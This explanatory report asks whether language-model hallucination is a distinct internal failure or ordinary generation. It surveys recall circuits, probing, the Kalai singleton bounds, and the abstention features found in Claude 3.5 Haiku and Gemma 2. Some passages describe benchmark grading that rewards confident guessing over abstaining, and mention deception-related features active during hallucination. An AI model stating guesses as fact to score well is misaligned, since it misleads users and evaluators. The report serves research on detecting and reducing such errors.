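# Is Language Model Hallucination a Distinct Failure or Ordinary Generation?

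## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most of what they produce is right, but some of it is false and reads exactly like the rest. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

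*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A model given the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of" typically continues with "Honolulu", which is correct. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", it may continue with "Portland", even though it has learned almost nothing about that name. Neither answer shows any sign of doubt. What, if anything, differs inside the model between the two cases?

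If hallucinations produce distinctive activity inside a model, software could detect them by monitoring that activity, without looking anything up. Otherwise, someone has to check the model's answers against outside evidence. Some researchers hold that hallucination is ordinary generation that happens to produce a falsehood, others that it is a failure to withhold an answer, and others that the word covers several different processes.

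### How a model produces an answer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. The model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

Nothing in this loop requires the model to have an answer before it starts on one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The birthday is in autumn. Scattered answers like these are what random drawing yields when the probability lies thinly over many dates. "I don't know" is a string of tokens too, and it competes with the dates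 on the same terms. When a model does decline to answer because it lacks the knowledge, the term is abstention. (Turning down a harmful request is a different matter.)

Between input and output lie the layers, a few dozen of them in models of modest size. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer then revises every list. The list that represents a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the hidden states of other tokens, while the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each hidden state separately. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, then

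$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds. Because the layers work by addition, a researcher can delete a single contribution and see what changes. The last token's hidden state at the final layer fixes the probabilities for the next token.

Models learn their behaviour in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, and so to imitate the distribution of what people have written. Accurate predictions count equally whether the text is true or false. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly through human ratings of its answers and often to reduce hallucinations. They can also use this stage to teach the model to abstain.

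### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, both tiny by today's standards, on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right next token is "Apple". They kept only prompts the models completed correctly. Slightly simplified, their finding is that recall happens in three steps.

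The early layers first enrich the subject. The last token of the name gathers information about the whole name, and its hidden state comes to encode related concepts. When Geva and colleagues translated the hidden state for "Iron Man" back into words, the top entries included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The MLPs add most of this information. When the researchers set the early MLP contributions to zero, the share of subject-related words among the top entries fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they removed attention instead.

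Attention then carries this information to the last token of the prompt, where the answer has to appear. Geva and colleagues tested this by stopping the last token from reading the subject's tokens across a band of middle and upper layers, and the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which state what the prompt asks about the subject, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. So the last token already has the information about what is being asked when the information about the subject arrives.

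In the third step, the upper layers extract the attribute needed to answer the question. In the cases where the researchers observed this, the right answer had ranked about 1,000th on average among the words readable from the subject's hidden state, and extraction moved it to first place. Attention also does most of the extracting, so carrying and extracting are nearly one operation in the original account. Cheang and colleagues are among those who later described them as separate steps.

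Geva and colleagues studied only correct predictions and observed this kind of extraction in roughly 70% of them. Their account therefore leaves some correct answers unexplained and does not address wrong ones. It easily explains "Honolulu", but "Portland" is harder to explain because the early layers have little to add to the name Brenda Johnston, yet the model still produces a city.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

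A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. To build one for hallucination, a researcher might ask a model two thousand questions, record a hidden state for each, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. The classifier is often just a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The researcher then tests how well it works on new questions.

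Hallucination detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucination above a random correct answer. For example, suppose a detector scores five answers. Two are hallucinations, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three are correct, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucination scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a hallucination and a correct answer, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging an answer as a hallucination, and it is not the percentage of answers that the detector classifies correctly.

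Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often takes part in many unrelated functions. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders and similar tools to break a model's activity into features, which are patterns that often match a recognisable concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

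A researcher's label for a feature is a hypothesis until someone tests it with an intervention, which means changing the model's internal activity to see whether its output changes, as Geva and colleagues did in their blocking experiment. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model represented Texas as an intermediate step. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that those features do what their labels suggest, at least on this prompt. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

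### Three meanings of "distinct"

Someone who calls hallucination distinct may mean any of three things. A *decodable difference* is one an observer can read from the model's hidden states, for instance with a probe. A *difference in process* means that the model produces false answers through different steps than correct ones. A *difference in control* means that the model itself uses an internal signal to govern what it says, for example by abstaining when the signal is weak. A decodable difference can be mistaken for evidence of one of the other two.

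A model could go through identical steps for every name but make more mistakes with obscure ones. Its hidden states would probably reflect how familiar a name is, so a probe could detect hallucinations well by measuring only familiarity, even though the model's steps were the same. Cheang and colleagues tested a detector that used only the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. On hallucinations that drew little on anything learned about the subject, its AUROC was 0.87 for a LLaMA model. Probes of the model's internals reached 0.91 to 0.93 on the same task.

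A successful probe does not establish control either. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model it reads. A good score therefore shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Probes can decode a fair amount even from randomised networks. In some experiments, researchers erased a property that probes had easily decoded, and the model's performance barely suffered.

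Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested for control directly in seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the larger models, a probe detected hallucinations better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.67 in the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers then pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction at six different strengths, but no false answer became correct. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they pushed at only one layer and one position, and they accept that a more sophisticated intervention might succeed. More fundamentally, no push can supply a fact the model never learned, so a fairer test of control would be whether the push made the model abstain.

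*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly, so its errors were not hallucinations. They broke a truth probe down into features, then compared the 100 features that the probe weighted most with the 100 to which the model's "True" or "False" answer was most sensitive. Twelve features were in both groups. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing an equal number that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. A probe may well therefore pick up some information that the model uses, along with much that it does not.

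A difference in process need not bring control. A model could guess by one route and recall by another, yet state both results in the same tone. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56. When a question left out its subject, so that the model had to guess, hedging did not distinguish correct guesses from incorrect ones. The study measured wording rather than internal routes, so it cannot show whether the routes differed, but any difference was barely visible in the wording.

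The reverse inference does hold, because a signal that controls the output must be present somewhere in the model's activity, where a good enough probe could in principle find it.

### Why falsehood and process can come apart

Whether an answer is true depends on the world as well as on the model, so a simple comparison of true outputs with false ones is unreliable. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may have only matched a Swedish-sounding name to Sweden, in which case the answer is right by luck.

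They set out to separate these cases in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They counted a prediction as guesswork if it changed across paraphrases of the prompt. To isolate rules of thumb, they used invented people, about whom the models could have memorised nothing. For exact recall, they required a stable, correct answer about a well-known subject, with no superficial cue that could give the answer away. They then damaged the subject's representation and restored hidden states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. In exact recall, the decisive states were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. In guesswork, they were in the late layers at the end of the prompt. For rules of thumb, no single position was decisive.

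This work also corrects the earlier account of recall. In the dataset that Geva and colleagues used, GPT-2 had completed 1,209 prompts correctly. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these completions probably relied on rules of thumb, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. The subject's tokens remained important when they looked at exact recall alone, but much of the apparent importance of the other words in the prompt was due to guesses.

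Philosophers call a lucky guess a case of epistemic luck. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies Ernest Sosa's version of the idea to language models, whose outputs "can be accurate without being apt," meaning correct but not through competence.

The mismatch also occurs the other way round, when recall works as it should but returns a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues note that training text inevitably contains "errors and half-truths", and a model can recall a popular misconception as easily as a fact. A related error can occur even when the training text contains no false sentence. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago".

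| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model draws on what it has learned about the subject | "Honolulu" for Obama | "Chicago" for Obama, or a misconception from the training text |
| The model guesses or follows a rule of thumb | "Sweden" for a Swedish-sounding name | "Portland" for Brenda Johnston |

A study that compares true answers with false ones compares the columns of this table, and each column mixes both rows. If the false column holds more guesses, a probe can learn to detect guessing and appear to detect falsehood. It will then flag lucky guesses as false and miss misconceptions. Evidence that hallucination has its own signature has to rule this out, for instance by comparing true and false answers within one row.

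### Hallucination or confabulation

Some authors would rather replace the word "hallucination" with "confabulation", the production of a false memory without intent to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) explain in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a hallucination in psychiatry is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) report two more reasons in *Confabulation*: the term is less hurtful to people with mental illness, and healthy people confabulate too. They concede that both words are anthropomorphic.

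The term "confabulation" has problems too. People who confabulate typically believe what they say, according to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, which calls the flaws of language models only "functionally analogous". Researchers on language models have also given the word conflicting technical senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a wrong and arbitrary answer, one that can change from run to run. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a confabulation as an error that survives every rephrasing of the question, which would exclude the sotorasib error.

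Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term, and this report does too, because calling a model's errors confabulations suggests that they resemble the human kind, which is part of the question. Here, "hallucination" applies only to models and means a false statement presented as fact, whatever process produced it. "Confabulation" means a false memory or account that a person gives without intending to deceive, except when the report discusses an author's own use of the word for models.

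## The view that hallucination is ordinary generation

On the simplest account, a hallucination needs no special cause. The model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, as it always does, the software picks one, and the result is false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence in which Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A model that predicts text well should assign a high probability to "sandwich" after "tuna" and treat the whole sentence as plausible text. But if the same model generates such sentences freely, nearly all of them will be false, because its training doesn't establish what particular people ate.

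Kalai and Vempala turned this intuition into a theorem, which Kalai and colleagues generalised in the 2025 preprint that contains the birthday example. The current version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The central result is that a model that predicts text well will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. If that is right, we can explain why hallucinations exist without assuming a malfunction.

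### From judging text to generating it

The proof relies on the idea that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. It starts with a finite set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid (in the set $\mathcal{V}$) or an error (in the set $\mathcal{E}$). The training text contains only valid ones. The model gives every text a probability, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to texts in $\mathcal{E}$.

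Now use the model as a judge. Half the items in its test are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in training, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The judge accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it gets wrong (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

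The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model generates errors. If the judge accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The same error makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, so it counts at least twice as much in generation as in judging. The judge can also reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected texts make up 10% of the training text, and so 5% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its own output also consists of texts to which it gives a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Valid texts can make up only a small part of that 10%, because there are far fewer of them than errors, so the rest must be errors.

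The bound can be very close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of a person who never appears in the training data. It can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. In the version of the theorem that covers questions, the middle term is 2/364, because both the true date and "I don't know" count as valid. The bound is therefore 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

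The argument depends on $\delta$ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose texts above the threshold made up 70% of the training text but only 60% of the model's output. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would improve the model's predictions. Pretraining works by finding such improvements, so it should remove a gap this simple.

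A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. One that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is as large as the share of training responses that do give an answer. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and abstains when neither can answer. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained.

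### Facts that appear only once

How often a model misjudges whether a statement is correct depends on the kind of fact. A good model can learn to recognise misspellings because spelling follows patterns, but learning a million people's birthdays doesn't help it work out another person's. Kalai and Vempala call facts like birthdays arbitrary, and contrast them with systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning a rule. On arbitrary facts, a calibrated model will be wrong roughly as often as it has to answer about a fact that wasn't in its training data.

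Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often that will happen using only the training data, by counting the things that occur in it exactly once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the log, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. This is because if one of the 100 sightings, chosen at random, had come last, its species would have been new only if it appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 20 of the 100 sightings.

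Kalai and colleagues apply the same estimate to facts. Let $sr$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. Let $m$ be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of these concern people whose birthday appears only once, so the singleton rate is 0.20. With 364 wrong dates for each person, $2/m$ is about 0.005, and the last term, which allows for luck in sampling, is about 0.015. If questions about people come in the same proportions as in training, a perfectly calibrated model must then be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated learner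 has an error rate close to this minimum, at most 20.1% with these numbers.

The 20 million people who appear once in the training data help to estimate how often a question will concern someone who doesn't appear there at all. The unavoidable errors fall on questions about people who don't appear. A model with a perfect memory could still answer correctly about all 20 million who appear once.

The result assumes that the training examples are independent draws without errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Relaxing these assumptions would mostly raise the error rate. A more important assumption is that each right answer is random and independent of all the others, but real facts are rarely so arbitrary. For example, Saynova and colleagues found that a Swedish-sounding name is a clue to a birthplace. Wherever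 such clues exist, a guess will be right more often than the theorem allows.

The bound also fails to explain some notorious hallucinations. Authors publicise their work, so most book and article references occur many times in the training data and should have a low singleton rate, but models have still invented references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They give the same explanation for DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered either two or three. Models process tokens rather than letters, and DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly found one. "Ordinary generation" therefore covers at least two sources of error, facts missing from the training data and facts or skills the model learned badly, and the singleton rate measures only the first.

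### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers use post-training to reduce hallucinations in base models, but some remain. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model with a 1-in-365 chance of naming the right date earns 1/365 of a point on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know".

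Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though an answer that admits ignorance may still score below a fair one that contains hallucinations. The effect shows up on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, where OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

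The remedy they favour is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. So the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$. For thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

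Kalai and colleagues propose stating the grading rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it, and they tested this on four frontier models from late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This simple safeguard lowered every model's score under the usual grading, but raised every score when the question stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

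| | Accuracy, no safeguard | Accuracy, safeguard | Score with stated penalty, no safeguard | Score with stated penalty, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

This is good evidence that ordinary grading discourages developers from adopting a method that cuts errors. It is only indirect evidence that grading makes hallucination persist, because nobody in the study trained a model under each rule. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

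### Guesses or bullshit

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* reaches a similar view without the mathematics. A pupil who has no idea who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona could write "John Smith" and have perhaps a 1-in-10,000 chance of a point. Most pupils don't, because they would look foolish. Embarrassment doesn't deter a model, whose whole training consists of guessing. Alexander therefore tries to explain why models ever stop hallucinating, and his answer is post-training.

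The comparison is slightly inaccurate. In pretraining, a model outputs probabilities rather than committing to a guess, and its loss is higher the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. When it can't tell which date is right, it minimizes its expected loss by spreading probability over all 365. The guess appears only later, when the software samples one date and prints it as a statement.

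Alexander also argues that the model knows it is unlikely to be right, because features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates. If these features are more active during hallucinations than during correct answers, that would be evidence against the view that nothing unusual is happening, because hallucinations could then be detected from the model's internal activity. But the label is weak evidence by itself, since a feature labelled "deception" might respond to fiction or doubt.

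The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater take a harsher view in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They borrow the term from Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter, unlike a liar trying to hide the truth, does not care what the truth is. They argue that language models are designed to produce text that looks as though a person wrote it, with accuracy at best a by-product. On this view, true outputs are as much bullshit as false ones, and calling the false ones hallucinations wrongly suggests that the model normally perceives the world and has misperceived it this time. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They are confident that models produce soft bullshit, but think that whether models also produce hard bullshit depends on whether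 they can have intentions.

One reply is that a system's training goal does not determine how it works. To predict the word after "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it helps a model to have stored his birthplace, and Geva and colleagues traced how models retrieve such facts. Post-training also weakens the premise, since developers now try to make models give a right answer if possible, and no answer rather than a wrong one. They may do this badly, but a system adjusted for accuracy is not simply indifferent to it.

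Guessing also differs from bullshitting, because someone who guesses is trying to be right with too little information, while a bullshitter isn't trying to be right. But either speaker may be well aware of which answers rest on knowledge, as a student who bluffs through an essay usually is. So even if Hicks and colleagues are right that every output has the same aim, it does not follow that the model produces every output in the same way.

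### Tests and extensions of the theory

The most direct test of the singleton bound so far is a set of controlled simulations by Miao and Kearns (2025), *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. As they raised the share of facts that appeared once, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, as the bound allows. The same test would be hard to run on a commercial model, because nobody can easily count how often each fact occurs in its training data.

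Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that a badly calibrated model can avoid hallucinating only if it also stops saying anything new. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Since the training data contain only facts, a model that hallucinates must be innovating. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. Some of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weaken as the training data grow, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds do not weaken in this way, so more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates.

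Their proof uses Kalai and Vempala's strong assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A model then has no good reason to prefer one new statement to another, and the theory leaves almost no room for it to say something both new and true. The theory also defines a fact as anything the source of the training data can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia that stated a truth missing from Wikipedia would count as hallucinating.

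Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop that assumption for some unseen statements. They posit a frontier of candidate statements, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true given the training data. The expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on this frontier must lie between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. For example, this ratio is one to one if every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, and one to nine if every candidate has a 10% chance.

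They tested the link to facts that appear only once in training by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects on gene regulation. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result that postdated the model's training. In both fields, models made more discoveries when more of their training facts appeared only once, and the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. This is the best support for the view in recent work. The same tendency to go beyond the data produces both discoveries and falsehoods, and whether a proposal is one or the other depends at least in part on facts outside the model.

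In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study a more abstract setting, in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language, one at a time, and must keep producing new strings that belong to it. For every error rate above zero and up to 100%, they construct a collection of possible languages on which some algorithm can achieve that rate in the long run and none can do better. The result has little direct bearing on chatbots because, as earlier work showed, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors on any countable collection, and a collection is countable whenever each of its languages has a finite description. But it does show that the amount of unavoidable error can depend on what there is to learn, however the algorithm works.

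*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding that is harder for the guessing account to explain. The researchers wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist matched. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to recall the facts from the names alone. In many of these errors, the model chose the wrong scientist even though it answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

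Hu and colleagues think that common associations in the training data override the detail that matters in the prompt. If a prompt says that a physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, a model may still answer "Einstein", because the theory and the name occur together so often. That answer would be ordinary prediction driven by frequency, though not a guess made in ignorance. Their evidence is behavioural, and their mathematical model assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidate answers, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Still, their result shows how hallucination might be ordinary generation even if many hallucinations are not guesses.

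### Whether a wrong guess looks different inside

None of these theorems depends on how a model works. Kalai and colleagues' bound holds for any system that assigns probabilities to texts, so it cannot show that true and false answers come from the same process.

Their own proof contains a counterexample. The learner that nearly attains the minimum error rate has two separate routes. If a person's birthday was in the training data, it looks the date up. If not, it abstains as often as the training text would, and otherwise picks a date at random. Suppose it never abstains and, as in the earlier example, 20% of questions are about unfamiliar people. All its hallucinations come from the random route, and practically all its correct answers come from the lookup. An observer who could see which route it used would detect hallucinations with an AUROC above 0.999. A model that processed every name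 in the same way could have the same error rate, and the theorem would apply equally to both.

Kalai and Vempala discuss studies suggesting that a model's internal activity, or its answers to follow-up questions, can reveal when it is hallucinating. They consider these findings compatible with their own result. They write that even an ideally intelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text.

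The view therefore needs its own claim about what happens inside the model. A natural claim is that if what the model has learned supports two answers equally well, and only one is true, there is no internal difference between them that tracks which is true. The correct guess "Sweden" and the incorrect guess "Portland" should look alike internally if they are equally well supported. A probe that reliably separated false guesses from equally well-supported true ones would refute this prediction, but one that only separated guesses from recalled facts would not contradict it.

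The penalty rule raises a further difficulty. To answer only when its confidence is above $t$, a model needs some internal signal that tracks how likely its answer is to be right and affects what it says. The frontier models seem to have had such a signal. Under a one-point penalty, they scored 0.43, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.07 (in the order of the table) when the question did not mention the penalty, and 0.46, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.14 when it did. If the models had withheld more answers at random, they would have lost right and wrong answers in equal proportion, and these positive scores would have shrunk. Unless the new wording improved the answers in some other way, the models were withholding mainly answers they would have got wrong. But they withheld far too few, since at penalties of three and nine points all four scored below zero and would have done better to answer nothing.

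## The view that hallucination is a failure to hold back an answer

On the second view, guessing is normal for a language model, and a hallucination occurs when a separate check that should stop weak guesses fails to do so.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour makes this view plausible. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, without conversation formatting. It continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game, a sensible prediction because the name of a sport nearly always comes next in such a sentence. When a user asked the same model in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definite record of him. If it had answered "Pickleball" there too, we would only have needed to explain why it didn't abstain, because ordinary prediction already explains the guess.

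This is a claim about control, so it doesn't require a difference in process. But it does make two predictions that researchers can test: switching the check on or off should change whether the model answers, without changing what it knows, and the check should be off or too weak when the model hallucinates. (One theory of human confabulation, reality filtering, also blames a failed check.)

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains

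Lindsey and colleagues looked for the check with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features raise or lower one another's activity on a particular prompt. They computed each graph from a simplified copy of the model, so it is a hypothesis about the real model. They tested these hypotheses with interventions.

When the model is asked about Batkin, two pathways compete. Features related to sport push it towards naming a sport, while a group the researchers call "can't answer" features pushes it towards "I apologize". The "can't answer" features are also active when the model corrects the premise of a question or says it has too little information. Their main input comes from features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and the assistant, so they push the model towards declining by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to that push. These also seem to be on by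 default, because the pieces of the name and a general feature for first names are enough to activate them.

A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan overcomes this default. Features specific to Jordan activate others that the researchers label "known entity" and "known answer", and these suppress the "can't answer" features. The sports pathway then determines the output, and the model answers "Basketball". If this is right, the model has a detector for familiarity rather than for ignorance as such, and it abstains when that detector is inactive.

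The interventions mostly fitted this account. When Lindsey and colleagues raised the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they lowered the same features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

They also studied a hallucination that arose without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less familiar name and one of the study's authors, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Several known-answer features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Jordan, while none were active on the Batson question. Substantially suppressing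 these features on the Karpathy question allowed the "can't answer" features to recover, and the model eventually declined to answer.

So on the Karpathy question, the check responded to the person, though the question was about his papers. This was not exactly a breakdown, because familiarity with a name is a reasonable sign of knowing facts about the person, but it will fail whenever a famous person's name comes up in a question about a little-known fact. Once past the check, the model made a good guess, given that Karpathy works on deep learning.

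The evidence has serious gaps, most of which Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Raising the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model abstain, although the proposed circuit suggests it should have helped. More generally, the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and such interventions can show that features are able to change an answer without showing that they normally decide it. The researchers conclude that they have captured "only a part of the story". The account also rests on a handful of prompts in one model, and only one of those prompts produced a hallucination without intervention.

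### Familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2

An earlier study supports the same idea with far more examples. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They then searched for features that, in all four categories, were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the other way round.

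They found both known-entity and unknown-entity features, mostly in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". An unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". To check that the features weren't just reflecting quirks of their dataset, they tested them on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were more active on these titles, and the known-entity features were less active.

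Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. It abstained on some of them without intervention, and on nearly all when they raised the unknown-entity feature. Raising the known-entity feature made it abstain only slightly less. As in the study of Claude, the interventions were large, about twice the size of the hidden state. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and abstentions fell sharply. This suggests that the model's ordinary abstentions depend on that direction. The larger Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

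The features came from the base model, before post-training taught it to abstain. Post-training seems to have linked abstention to an existing signal of familiarity. That signal also affects attention. In the upper layers, the attention heads that extract facts about a subject attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and raising the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names.

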